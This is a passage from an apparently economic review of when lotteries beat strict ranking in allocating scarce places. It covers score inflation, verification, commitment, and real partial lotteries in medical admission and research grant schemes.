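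We can combine the two concerns in the example with merit from 0 to 1 and places for half the applicants. Suppose raising a score by x costs 4x², so nobody raises theirs by more than 0.5. The deterministic rule then needs a cutoff of 1, which the top half reach. Under a lottery in which the chance of a place rises by 0.8 for each unit of score, everyone raises their score by 0.1, and the chances run from 0.1 for the weakest applicant to 0.9 for the strongest. The table gives averages per applicant.

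| Rule | Matching efficiency if effort is wasted | Matching efficiency if effort raises merit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Graded odds | 0.317 | 0.367 | 0.46 |

The planner prefers the graded odds to the cutoff whenever α is below about 0.68 if effort is wasted, or about 0.49 if effort raises merit. Useful effort therefore weakens the case for randomising, but a planner who cares enough about the applicants would still randomise.

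### Whose improvement counts

Under the graded odds, half of the total improvement comes from people who don't get a place, and the table assigns no value to it. That improvement might matter to society even if it doesn't matter to the school. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) treats the school's and society's viewpoints separately. In its model, a score is the product of skill and effort, applicants compete for rank, and the school sets the chance of admission for each rank.

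They first compare rules with a single cutoff rank, above which everyone has the same chance of a place and below which nobody gets one. The school cares about the scores of the students it admits, and does best by admitting the top ranks with certainty. The applicants do best under a pure lottery, because then none of them has to work. For a society that values everybody's score, the best rule can lie between these two.

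With their illustrative cost and skill functions and places for a fifth of the applicants, strict selection uses up 65 percent of the value of the places in effort, and the admitted students have an average score of 1.6. If the top 40 percent instead each have an even chance, effort uses up 39 percent and the admitted students' average falls to about 1. But the average score in the whole pool rises from 0.32 to 0.40, because twice as many people work. Valvassori Bolgè's planner, who wants to maximize total effort, draws lots above a threshold for the same reason.

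Even a selfish school may gain from some randomness. Liu and colleagues give an example where a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest. The school does better with three levels of admission odds than with strict selection, because the best applicants then have to work for the highest level. Augias and Perez-Richet's result differs, probably because they assume that an improvement of a given size is equally hard for everyone, while in Liu and colleagues' model effort adds more to a skilled applicant's score.

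### When the planner can check claims

If a planner can check everyone about to receive a place and turn away liars, nobody gains by lying, so the planner doesn't need a lottery. Copenhagen came close to this when it asked families to prove that they had moved.

Checking can also lead to a deterministic rule when each check is costly to the planner. *Optimal Allocations with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2025) describes an earlier model of this kind, by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, with a single place. The planner names a favoured applicant in advance, who gets the place unless someone else claims merit above a threshold. In that case the planner gives it to the applicant whose merit minus the cost of checking is highest.

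Erlanson and Kleiner study a planner who has more places than checks, such as an immigration office with many work permits and few investigators. Applicants lose nothing by making a false claim unless the planner checks it. Although the planner cares only about merit, the best rule includes a lottery.

1. Applicants state their merit, and the planner applies two cutoffs that it has announced in advance.
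2. In the merit stage, an applicant above the higher cutoff gets a place if the claim ranks high enough for the number of places. An applicant between the cutoffs gets one only if the claim ranks high enough for the number of checks.
3. The planner checks as many of these winners as it can, chosen at random, and gives nothing to anyone it catches lying.
4. In the lottery stage, the planner draws lots for the remaining places among the remaining applicants.

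Their example has three applicants, two places and one check, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cutoffs are about 0.35 and 0.45. An honest applicant of merit 0 gets a place 35 percent of the time, through the lottery. If they claimed a merit of 1, they would always win in the merit stage, but the planner would check the claim 65 percent of the time, so lying would succeed no more often than honesty. The winners' total merit averages 1.223, compared with 1 under a pure lottery and 1.25 if the planner could see everyone's merit. A single check therefore recovers about nine tenths of the difference between the lottery and full information.

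Under Li and Qiu's rule for large pools, the planner randomises around the cutoff and gives the weakest applicants no chance of a place, since the cost of inflating is enough to deter them. Here lying is free, so the planner has to give the weakest a reasonable chance, while an applicant of merit 1 is certain of a place. The rule also depends on applicants not knowing each other's claims. An applicant who knew that two rivals had strong claims would expect no places to be left for the lottery, and would lie.

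### Penalties after the award

Sometimes the planner finds out only later whether it chose well, for example when a funded project ends or a new employee has worked for a few months. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a single prize whose winner can lose a share p of its value if the claim turns out to be false. A liar who wins keeps the remaining 1 − p. Honesty therefore requires that

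chance of the weakest applicant ≥ (1 − p) · chance of the strongest applicant

Giving the prize to the highest claim violates this condition because everyone would claim the maximum, and the planner would in effect be choosing at random. The best rule takes one of two forms, depending on the size of the pool.

- With few applicants, the planner accepts only claims between a floor and a ceiling and picks the highest, with a draw between equal claims. Applicants above the ceiling share a lottery, as do those below the floor if nobody is above it. The planner ranks strictly in between.
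- With many applicants, the floor and the ceiling merge. Everyone who claims to be above this single threshold goes on a shortlist, the others join it with a fixed probability, and the planner draws the winner from the list.

Suppose merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty for misreporting destroys 90 percent of the prize. In a large pool, the threshold is 0.76, and an applicant above it has ten times the chance of one below it. The winner's merit averages 0.76. Six applicants are enough to reach this average, and adding more does not raise it, whereas the best of 100 applicants would have an average merit of 0.99. Each added applicant lowers a weak applicant's chance of winning with an honest report, so the planner has to lower strong applicants' chances in proportion to keep weak applicants from misreporting.

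These lotteries are flat, unlike the sloping odds in Li and Qiu's model, because the penalty for lying does not depend on the size of the lie. They also serve a different purpose, since neither Erlanson and Kleiner nor Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk count the applicants' welfare. Incomplete checking can therefore give even a planner who cares only about merit a reason to randomise.

### When some applicants inflate more easily

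The earlier example with two groups of applicants suggested that unequal costs of inflating favour randomising. Li and Qiu leave this case open. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) reach a related conclusion in a model where the planner cares only about accuracy.

Their planner gives each applicant an amount y, such as a credit limit, and wants it to be as close as possible to the applicant's merit θ. The planner uses a rule of the form y = βs + a constant, where s is the score and β is the weight on it. Applicants inflate more when the score counts for more, and some are better at it than others:

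s = θ + βg

Here g is an applicant's gaming ability. If g were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount and the planner could subtract it. When g varies, a high score may come from high merit or skilful gaming, and a larger β makes it harder to tell which.

Suppose merit and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The amount given then misses the applicant's merit by an average squared error of

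(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term measures how far the planner underuses true differences in merit, and the second is the error from gaming.

| How the planner sets the weight | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 0 | 1 |
| Assumes that nobody will game them | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

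A planner who doesn't anticipate gaming does no better here than one who ignores the scores. Re-estimating helps, but it settles on a weight, β = 0.68, that is too high. At that weight, the rule is the best response to the scores applicants send, so reducing β slightly does almost no direct harm and makes the scores more informative.

Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025) extends this model to several measures, such as grades, references and test results. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ball finds that under certain conditions a planner who can commit should make the decision less sensitive to each of them.

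A planner who sets credit limits can put less weight on the score without using a lottery, because a limit can take any value. When the planner allocates whole places, the natural counterpart is to make the chance of a place rise less steeply with the score. Frankel and Kartik's planner also doesn't count applicants' effort as a loss, and counting it would lower the best weight further.

Strict ranking does better if gaming ability g rises with merit θ. If g were proportional to θ, inflation would widen the gaps between applicants' scores without changing their order, and the planner could still pick the best. The planner therefore needs to know who the skilled gamers are as well as how many there are. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when gaming ability is private, the best rule may even have the planner ask applicants for inflated scores and choose at random which score to ask for.

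Liu and colleagues look at inequality between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have the same range of skills, but one comes from worse schools, so its members score 20 percent lower for the same skill and effort. With their illustrative functions and places for a fifth of the applicants, strict selection admits 29 percent of the advantaged group and 11 percent of the other. If everyone scoring in the top 40 percent instead has a 50 percent chance of a place, the rates are 23 and 17 percent. A pure lottery makes them equal. Randomising narrows the gap because it makes the distorted score matter less. A planner who can see which school applicants attended could correct the scores directly and would not need to randomise for this purpose.

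### Who applies

Li and Qiu assume that the number of applicants is fixed and that applying is free. In practice, a lottery might attract people who would not have entered a strict competition, which would add to the work of assessing applications.

In the cutoff example, with places for half the applicants and η equal to 2, suppose that applying takes effort worth 0.05, a twentieth of the value of a place. Under strict ranking, only the half of the population who expect to win apply. Under the rule without inflation, where the chances rise from 0 at merit 0.25 to 1 at merit 0.75, everyone above about 0.275 applies, which is 72.5 percent. Applicants still spend far less, an average of about 0.04 each, compared with 0.25 under strict ranking. The extra assessments would cancel this saving only if each cost the planner about as much as a place is worth to an applicant. In the British grant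 schemes described earlier, applicants bore most of the cost of the process.

A pure lottery is much more exposed to entry by weak applicants. If people of merit 0 entered and doubled the number of applicants, the winners' average merit would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. These newcomers would have no chance under the rule without inflation, so they would have no reason to apply. The lotteries for planners with few checks or weak penalties are also exposed, because they have to give the weakest applicants a chance.

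This assumes that applicants know how good they are and that the planner's scores are accurate. If reviewers make mistakes, a weak applicant may win a place even under strict ranking. Azrieli (2024), in *Temporary exclusion in repeated contests*, studies researchers who compete for awards year after year, and notes that such mistakes can encourage weak proposals, which take up reviewers' time and sometimes win. His remedy is to bar rejected applicants from the next round, so a researcher whose weak proposal is rejected can't apply with a better one a year later. When the award is valuable enough, this keeps low-quality proposals out, and the more able researchers become the most selective about when to apply.

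Barring unsuccessful applicants from reapplying fits poorly with a lottery, since some of them would have lost only through bad luck. A funder could bar only the applicants it rejected on merit, not those who lost the draw.

### Keeping the promise

Strict ranking has a practical advantage because, unlike a lottery, it gives the planner no reason to abandon it once the signals are in. In the cutoff example, once everyone has reported honestly, taking the top half instead of drawing lots would raise the winners' merit by about 0.01 per applicant. Any planner with α above 0 would be tempted to do this, since applicants have already made their effort and a place is worth the same to everyone, so their total utility would not change.

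The planner would gain little from breaking the promise compared with what would be lost if applicants came to expect strict ranking. They would inflate their reports again, and each would lose 0.25 on average. Suppose the planner runs the scheme every year, and one broken promise would make applicants expect strict ranking from then on. A planner with α = 0.8 would then keep the promise as long as each year counted at least a sixth as much as the one before. A planner running a one-off scheme, or an official who expects to leave soon, has less reason to keep it.

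Frankel and Kartik's planner has the same difficulty. When the planner puts a weight of 0.59 on scores, they become so informative that an analyst estimating the link between score and merit would recommend a weight of 0.74. A planner who followed such advice every year would end up at 0.68. Competition can make this worse. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to its rivals, so the government might have to impose the flatter rule in such markets.

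Deterministic rules can also require commitment. In Augias and Perez-Richet's example, the cutoff is 1, so the planner has to reject an applicant of merit 0.9 even though anyone above 0 is worth admitting. They show that the planner does not need to commit if an intermediary with the same aims, such as an examination board, runs the test and reports only who passed, because the planner then cannot tell an applicant of merit 0.9 from one of merit −2.

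Perez-Richet and Skreta's certifier can do the same for a lottery by carrying out the draw and passing on only the winners' names. Passing on broad grades would not be enough, because the odds would then jump from one grade to the next. Another solution is to fix the odds in law, as the American visa rule does. It sets the number of entries for each wage level in a published regulation, which officials cannot change after seeing who has registered.

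### How the assumptions affect the case for lotteries

| Assumption | Effect on the case for lotteries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effort raises real merit | Weaker; a cutoff is best unless places are fixed and the applicants' welfare counts for a lot | Augias and Perez-Richet |
| The planner values only the scores of those admitted | Weaker, except when a few applicants are far ahead of the rest | Liu and colleagues |
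| The planner can check some of the winners | Survives for applicants without top claims | Erlanson and Kleiner |
| The planner can penalise a winner who lied | Survives as a flat lottery or a shortlist | Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk |
| Some applicants inflate more easily | Stronger; scores should count for less | Frankel and Kartik |
| Selection is noisy and people choose whether to apply | Weaker if weak applicants have a real chance | Azrieli |
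| The planner cannot commit | Weaker unless another body runs the draw or the law fixes the odds | Frankel and Kartik |

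## Lotteries in university admission and research funding

The examples of gains from randomising so far have used invented numbers. Krishna and colleagues estimate the gains for university admission in Turkey, where applicants sit a central exam and those with the highest scores win the most sought-after places. Students prepare with tutors and cram schools, and much of this preparation only teaches them how to do well in the exam. The proposed reform keeps the exam but gives everyone whose rank falls within a certain range the same score. A lottery then allocates among them the places they would have won as a group.

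### When a lottery helps even the strongest students

Suppose that a place is worth 1, there are places for half the students, and ability x runs from 0 to 1. Reaching a given score takes effort c/x, so it is easier for abler students. As in the cutoff example, the score needed for a place rises until the last student admitted, who has median ability m, just breaks even, so c equals m. A stronger student of ability x then gains 1 − m/x after subtracting effort. A pure lottery would give every student an expected gain of 1/2.

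If many students are nearly as able as the best, competition is fierce. If m is 0.7, even the most able student keeps only 0.3 and would prefer the lottery. If m is 0.2, the most able student keeps 0.8, and a lottery would harm everyone with ability above 0.4.

Krishna and colleagues prove that a similar comparison determines whether to pool any single range of ranks. The strongest student in the range has the most to lose from pooling, so if that student gains, everyone else in the range does too. Students above the range also gain, as they do under Li and Qiu's rule, and nothing changes for students below it.

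Pooling students within a range of ability harms nobody if abler students are common enough in that range. The exact condition is that, at every level of ability in the range, the share of pooled students below that level is no larger than it would be if ability were evenly spread. The condition does not depend on how much students value each university, as long as they all rank the universities in the same order.

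Students in this model must make an effort to show any merit, whereas Li and Qiu's applicants can show their true merit without effort. Odds that rise with the merit shown would therefore require effort from students here, so everyone in a pool gets the same odds.

### The estimate for Turkey

The data, which include exam statistics and an applicant survey from 2002, do not show students' abilities or how burdensome they find effort, so Krishna and colleagues infer both from students' choices.

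1. Students can retake the exam every year, and only the last attempt counts. Even students with nearly perfect scores often retake it, which implies that the value of a place rises steeply at the very top.
2. Before the exam, students choose a public, private or selective high school, with or without preparatory courses. The share choosing each option, compared with how much it raises scores, reveals what it costs them.
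3. The last step finds the distribution of ability under which the scores in the data would be each student's best choice.

About 52 percent of students have abilities in the lowest 9 percent of the scale, and that group includes enough abler students that pooling it harms nobody. Given the estimated values of places, the planner can extend the pool to the bottom 63 percent of students before the student at its top would lose. Average utility then rises by 32 percent, with students in the pool gaining 83 percent on average and those above it unaffected. The abler students in the pool get worse places, but they no longer make any effort to prepare.

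Li and Qiu's theory for large pools predicts a lottery in a band around the cutoff, while Krishna and colleagues' lottery covers the bottom of the ranking. The aims differ, as Krishna and colleagues look for reforms that leave no student worse off and give no weight to the universities' interest in getting the ablest students.

The estimate also depends on treating preparation as a pure cost. Any benefit that students get from a better school already lowers the costs inferred from their choices, but the estimate omits benefits to anyone else. A reform that left most students with no reason to prepare could reduce learning that matters to others. The result still holds when the simulation allows for luck in the exam and for retakes, which the basic theory leaves out.

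A laboratory experiment with 602 people tested whether they would respond as the theory predicts. Each decided how much to spend on virtual study materials to meet different colleges' admission thresholds. Pooling raised the average payoff by 18.9 percent, close to the predicted 20 percent. The theory predicted no effect on participants with high ability, but they lost 1.7 percent on average because some chose the free lottery over a better college they could have paid to reach. Krishna and colleagues think these participants liked the lottery for its own sake. Since the experimenters fixed the thresholds in advance, the experiment shows how people choose between effort and a lottery, but not what thresholds competition between them would produce.

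### Choosing how much chance to add

In Yan's model, the planner also cares how able the winners are. The planner has a fixed number of places to fill, and each applicant chooses between high and low performance. High performance takes effort, which is easier for abler applicants, so only those above some cutoff in ability make the effort. Any two rules that produce the same cutoff give the same ability among winners and waste the same amount of applicants' effort.

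In a simple model, two applicants compete for one place that each values at 1. Ability a is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and performing well takes effort 1 − a. If only one applicant performs well, that applicant wins with probability p. Otherwise a coin toss decides. Performing well raises the chance of winning by p − 1/2 whatever the rival does, so applicants with ability above 3/2 − p make the effort.

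| Chance that the better performer wins | Winner's average ability | Total effort | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.8 or more |
| 5/6 | 0.574 | 0.11 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 or less |

A pure lottery can be the best rule here even for a planner who cares about merit, because the planner learns nothing about applicants who make no effort. Yan suggests that a planner could reach any point between the two extremes by deliberately misrecording performance. Recording each result wrongly with a probability of one in six would produce the middle row. A published draw with the same odds would be easier to defend.

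Yan concludes that a planner can hardly ever improve selection or reduce waste without making the other worse. This result probably depends on performance having only two levels. In the earlier example with places for half of a large pool, replacing a flat lottery with odds that rise with performance over the same band raised both matching efficiency and the applicants' utility.

### The Dutch weighted lottery

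From the 1970s the Netherlands drew lots for places in medical school. Wouters, Croiset and Kusurkar (2018) describe a lottery that at first gave everyone the same chance and later favoured applicants with better school grades. Those with an average of at least 8 out of 10 were guaranteed a place. The chance of admission thus rose with merit until it became certain, as it does under Li and Qiu's rule for large pools. But the Dutch lottery also gave weaker applicants a chance, and applicants just short of an 8 had a strong reason to raise their average.

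Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* recounts how the lottery ended. Many people thought that motivation and aptitude should count, and that a place was wasted if a weak student took it from a better one and then dropped out. From 2000, medical programmes could select half of their students themselves, and from 2017 they had to select all of them.

Studies comparing students admitted by lottery with those admitted by selection have had mixed results. A 2014 study by Schripsema and colleagues, which Yan cites, found that lottery entrants tended to do worse than selected students. Erasmus Magazine's *House of Representatives supports return of lottery system* reports that researchers at Groningen concluded in 2017 that the two groups' results differed little, while Maastricht University found that its selected students did better. These comparisons cannot separate what a selection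 procedure detects from the motivation of the students who choose to go through it. If the true difference is small, selection takes effort but admits only slightly better students.

The same article offers some evidence of that effort, describing more than forty students who said they had deliberately repeated the fifth of six years of pre-university school to raise their average grade. Nobody counted how many did this under the weighted lottery, which also rewarded grades. Applicants under selection also submitted CVs and motivation letters and sat tests. IamExpat's *Dutch universities implement lottery system to increase diversity of medical students* reports that experts argue this favours families who can pay for tutoring. In the terms of Li and Qiu's model, these families have a lower cost of inflating their scores, which can be a reason to make scores count for less.

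In February 2023 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a bill to let universities admit students by lottery again. Folia's *Lower House passes bill* (2023) lists three permitted methods: selection, an equal lottery, and a combination of the two, which could include a lottery weighted by merit. Eight medical schools told the newspaper Trouw that they planned to replace selection wholly or partly with a lottery, to improve equality of opportunity and reduce pressure on students. Five programmes still select applicants at admission.

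The University of Groningen's *UG framework for admission to fixed quota degree programmes* (2023) allows selection, an unweighted lottery, or both, to limit inequality of opportunity and keep the procedure transparent. It leaves out a lottery whose odds rise gradually with merit, which Li and Qiu's theory favours. If a programme selects some students and draws lots among the rest, an applicant's chance of admission jumps to certainty at the cutoff for selection, so applicants just below it still have a reason to exaggerate their merit.

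### Partial lotteries for research grants

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to award grants by lottery. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the council's Explorer Grants, which are worth 150,000 New Zealand dollars each and support unconventional ideas. Three assessors read each short, anonymous application and vote on whether it is potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two votes in favour enter the draw.

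The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) keep this design, with a third criterion and no ranking of applications. However, the Council makes the final decisions and considers government priorities, so it may not always follow the draw.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a similar lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and every application that meets it enters the draw.

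The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries only for proposals near the funding cutoff. Its statisticians use the reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's quality, with a range that reflects the uncertainty of the estimate. If there is money for 50 proposals, the fiftieth-highest estimate becomes the provisional funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose range lies entirely above the line and rejects those whose range lies entirely below it. The rest can go into a draw, though the panel may decide to fund none of them.

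A German foundation for university teaching holds a lottery before reviewing proposals for its Freiraum grants. Applicants submit a text of 1,500 characters, and the foundation draws 500 applicants to write full proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 round in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*.

| Scheme | Check before the draw | Who enters the draw | Chance in the draw |
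|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 2013–2019 | Majority vote on set criteria | 86 of 394 applications | 65% |
| British Academy | Quality threshold | about 60% of applications | about 45% |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | Estimated range of quality | Proposals near the funding line | varies |
| Freiraum, 2024 | Formal eligibility only | 5,792 of 6,033 applications | 9%, then review |

The 45 percent figure combines the British Academy's pass rate with the 27 percent overall success rate that SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias* gives for 2024.

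The chance of a grant jumps at the threshold from zero to 65 percent in New Zealand and 45 percent at the British Academy, so applicants near it have a strong reason to oversell their ideas. The Swiss lottery is for applicants near the funding line, roughly where the theory would put it, but it also gives them all the same odds.

### Time, applicants and winners

Supporters of lotteries expect researchers to spend less time on proposals once they know that luck plays a part. In the New Zealand survey, 126 of the 325 people invited replied. Of these, 75 percent said the lottery had made no difference to the time they spent, 16 percent said they had spent less, and 5 percent said more. Several commented that they still had to convince the assessors before they could enter the draw, which fits the theory that the threshold determines effort. The median applicant spent 10 days, less than in the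 British and Australian schemes described earlier, but the New Zealand grants are also smaller and the form is only six pages long.

A lottery also brings in more applicants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports more than 1,100 applications in the latest round, up from about 600 before the trial. Each applicant would have to spend about 45 percent less time for the total time spent applying to stay the same, and the New Zealand survey suggests that few would. The Academy introduced the lottery partly to save applicants' time, but the announcement gives no figures for the time they spent.

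Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, compared the scheme that adopted partial randomisation with the Academy's fellowships, before and after the switch. They estimate that the lottery attracted about 500 additional applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers, whose share of awards increased from 11 to 17 percent.

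At the Volkswagen Foundation, which introduced a partial lottery in 2017, women's share of approved proposals rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applications. These figures do not measure whether the funded research changed in quality.

The Freiraum lottery saves time by sparing most applicants from writing a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimate that applying, reviewing and administration cost 4.2 million euros, about 8 percent of the money available, compared with 13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had submitted a full proposal. The 13.1 million figure is based on asking applicants whether they would have submitted one, without telling them the odds. At the expected success rate of about 4 percent, some would probably have decided not to apply.

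Even the short text took applicants and their colleagues about 11 hours, so roughly two thirds of all application time went into entering the lottery.

Holding a lottery before peer review can lose a lot of merit. If merit were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and reviewers judged it perfectly, the 152 winners from 461 full proposals would have an average merit of about 0.84, compared with 0.99 if reviewers had chosen them from the whole pool. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the true loss is smaller, but Luebber and colleagues could not measure it because they had no access to the proposals. Women's share of awards rose from 38 to 47 percent, but the previous rule was first come, first served, so the rise is not evidence of an advantage over ordinary peer review.

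None of these evaluations measures whether applicants exaggerate less under a lottery. The closest is the New Zealand survey, where a quarter of respondents said the lottery had affected how they approached or wrote their application, but they were not asked about exaggeration, and some were recalling an application from five years earlier. A direct test would compare what applicants promise with what they deliver, both with and without a lottery.

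### Reviewers who cannot separate close proposals

Funders mostly justify lotteries on grounds other than inflated claims. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery among good proposals because review panels cannot rank them accurately and bias influences the panels' decisions. New Zealand's Health Research Council wanted a fair and transparent way to choose between equally qualified applicants.

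虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 proposals to the American National Institutes of Health and hardly agreed at all. The article also reports an objection from philosophers of science that a draw ignores how well a project fits the methods and open questions of its field, which experts can judge. This objection is weaker against a lottery among proposals that experts have already approved.

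Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, develop the argument about reviewers into a method called MERIT. Like the Swiss foundation, it starts from a range of possible quality for each proposal. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. MERIT sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly best proposals funded under the least favourable ranking that the ranges allow.

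Suppose there is money for one of two proposals, and the quality of A lies between 4 and 8 and that of B between 3 and 5. A funder who always picks A makes the wrong choice if B is better. A coin toss picks the better proposal half the time, whichever that is, so MERIT tosses a coin. Under the Swiss method, with an estimate of 6 for A, B's whole range lies below the funding line and A wins outright. That is probably more sensible here, because B can be better only if A is near the bottom of its range. MERIT ignores how far the ranges overlap because it is meant for funders who cannot put reliable probabilities on their reviewers' errors.

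MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies wholly above the funded proposal's range, but this can happen in a lottery among everyone who passes a threshold, like those in New Zealand and at the British Academy.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that uncertainty gives a funder no reason to randomise if the funder trusts a probability model of the reviews. The expected result of a lottery is an average over the selections it might produce, so at least one of those selections must be as good as the average, and the funder can choose it. The Swiss foundation uses such a model, so by its own assumptions its draw can lower the expected quality of what it funds. The loss is small when the proposals in the draw are nearly equal, and the draw may still save the panel time or prevent bias.

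The proof takes the reviews as given, whereas Li and Qiu's planner randomises to change what applicants submit. Better reviewing can weaken the first reason for a lottery while strengthening the second. It helps a funder separate close proposals, so the funder has less need of a lottery to choose between them. But it also makes the chance of a grant rise more steeply with the quality of the proposal, which gives applicants more reason to polish and oversell.
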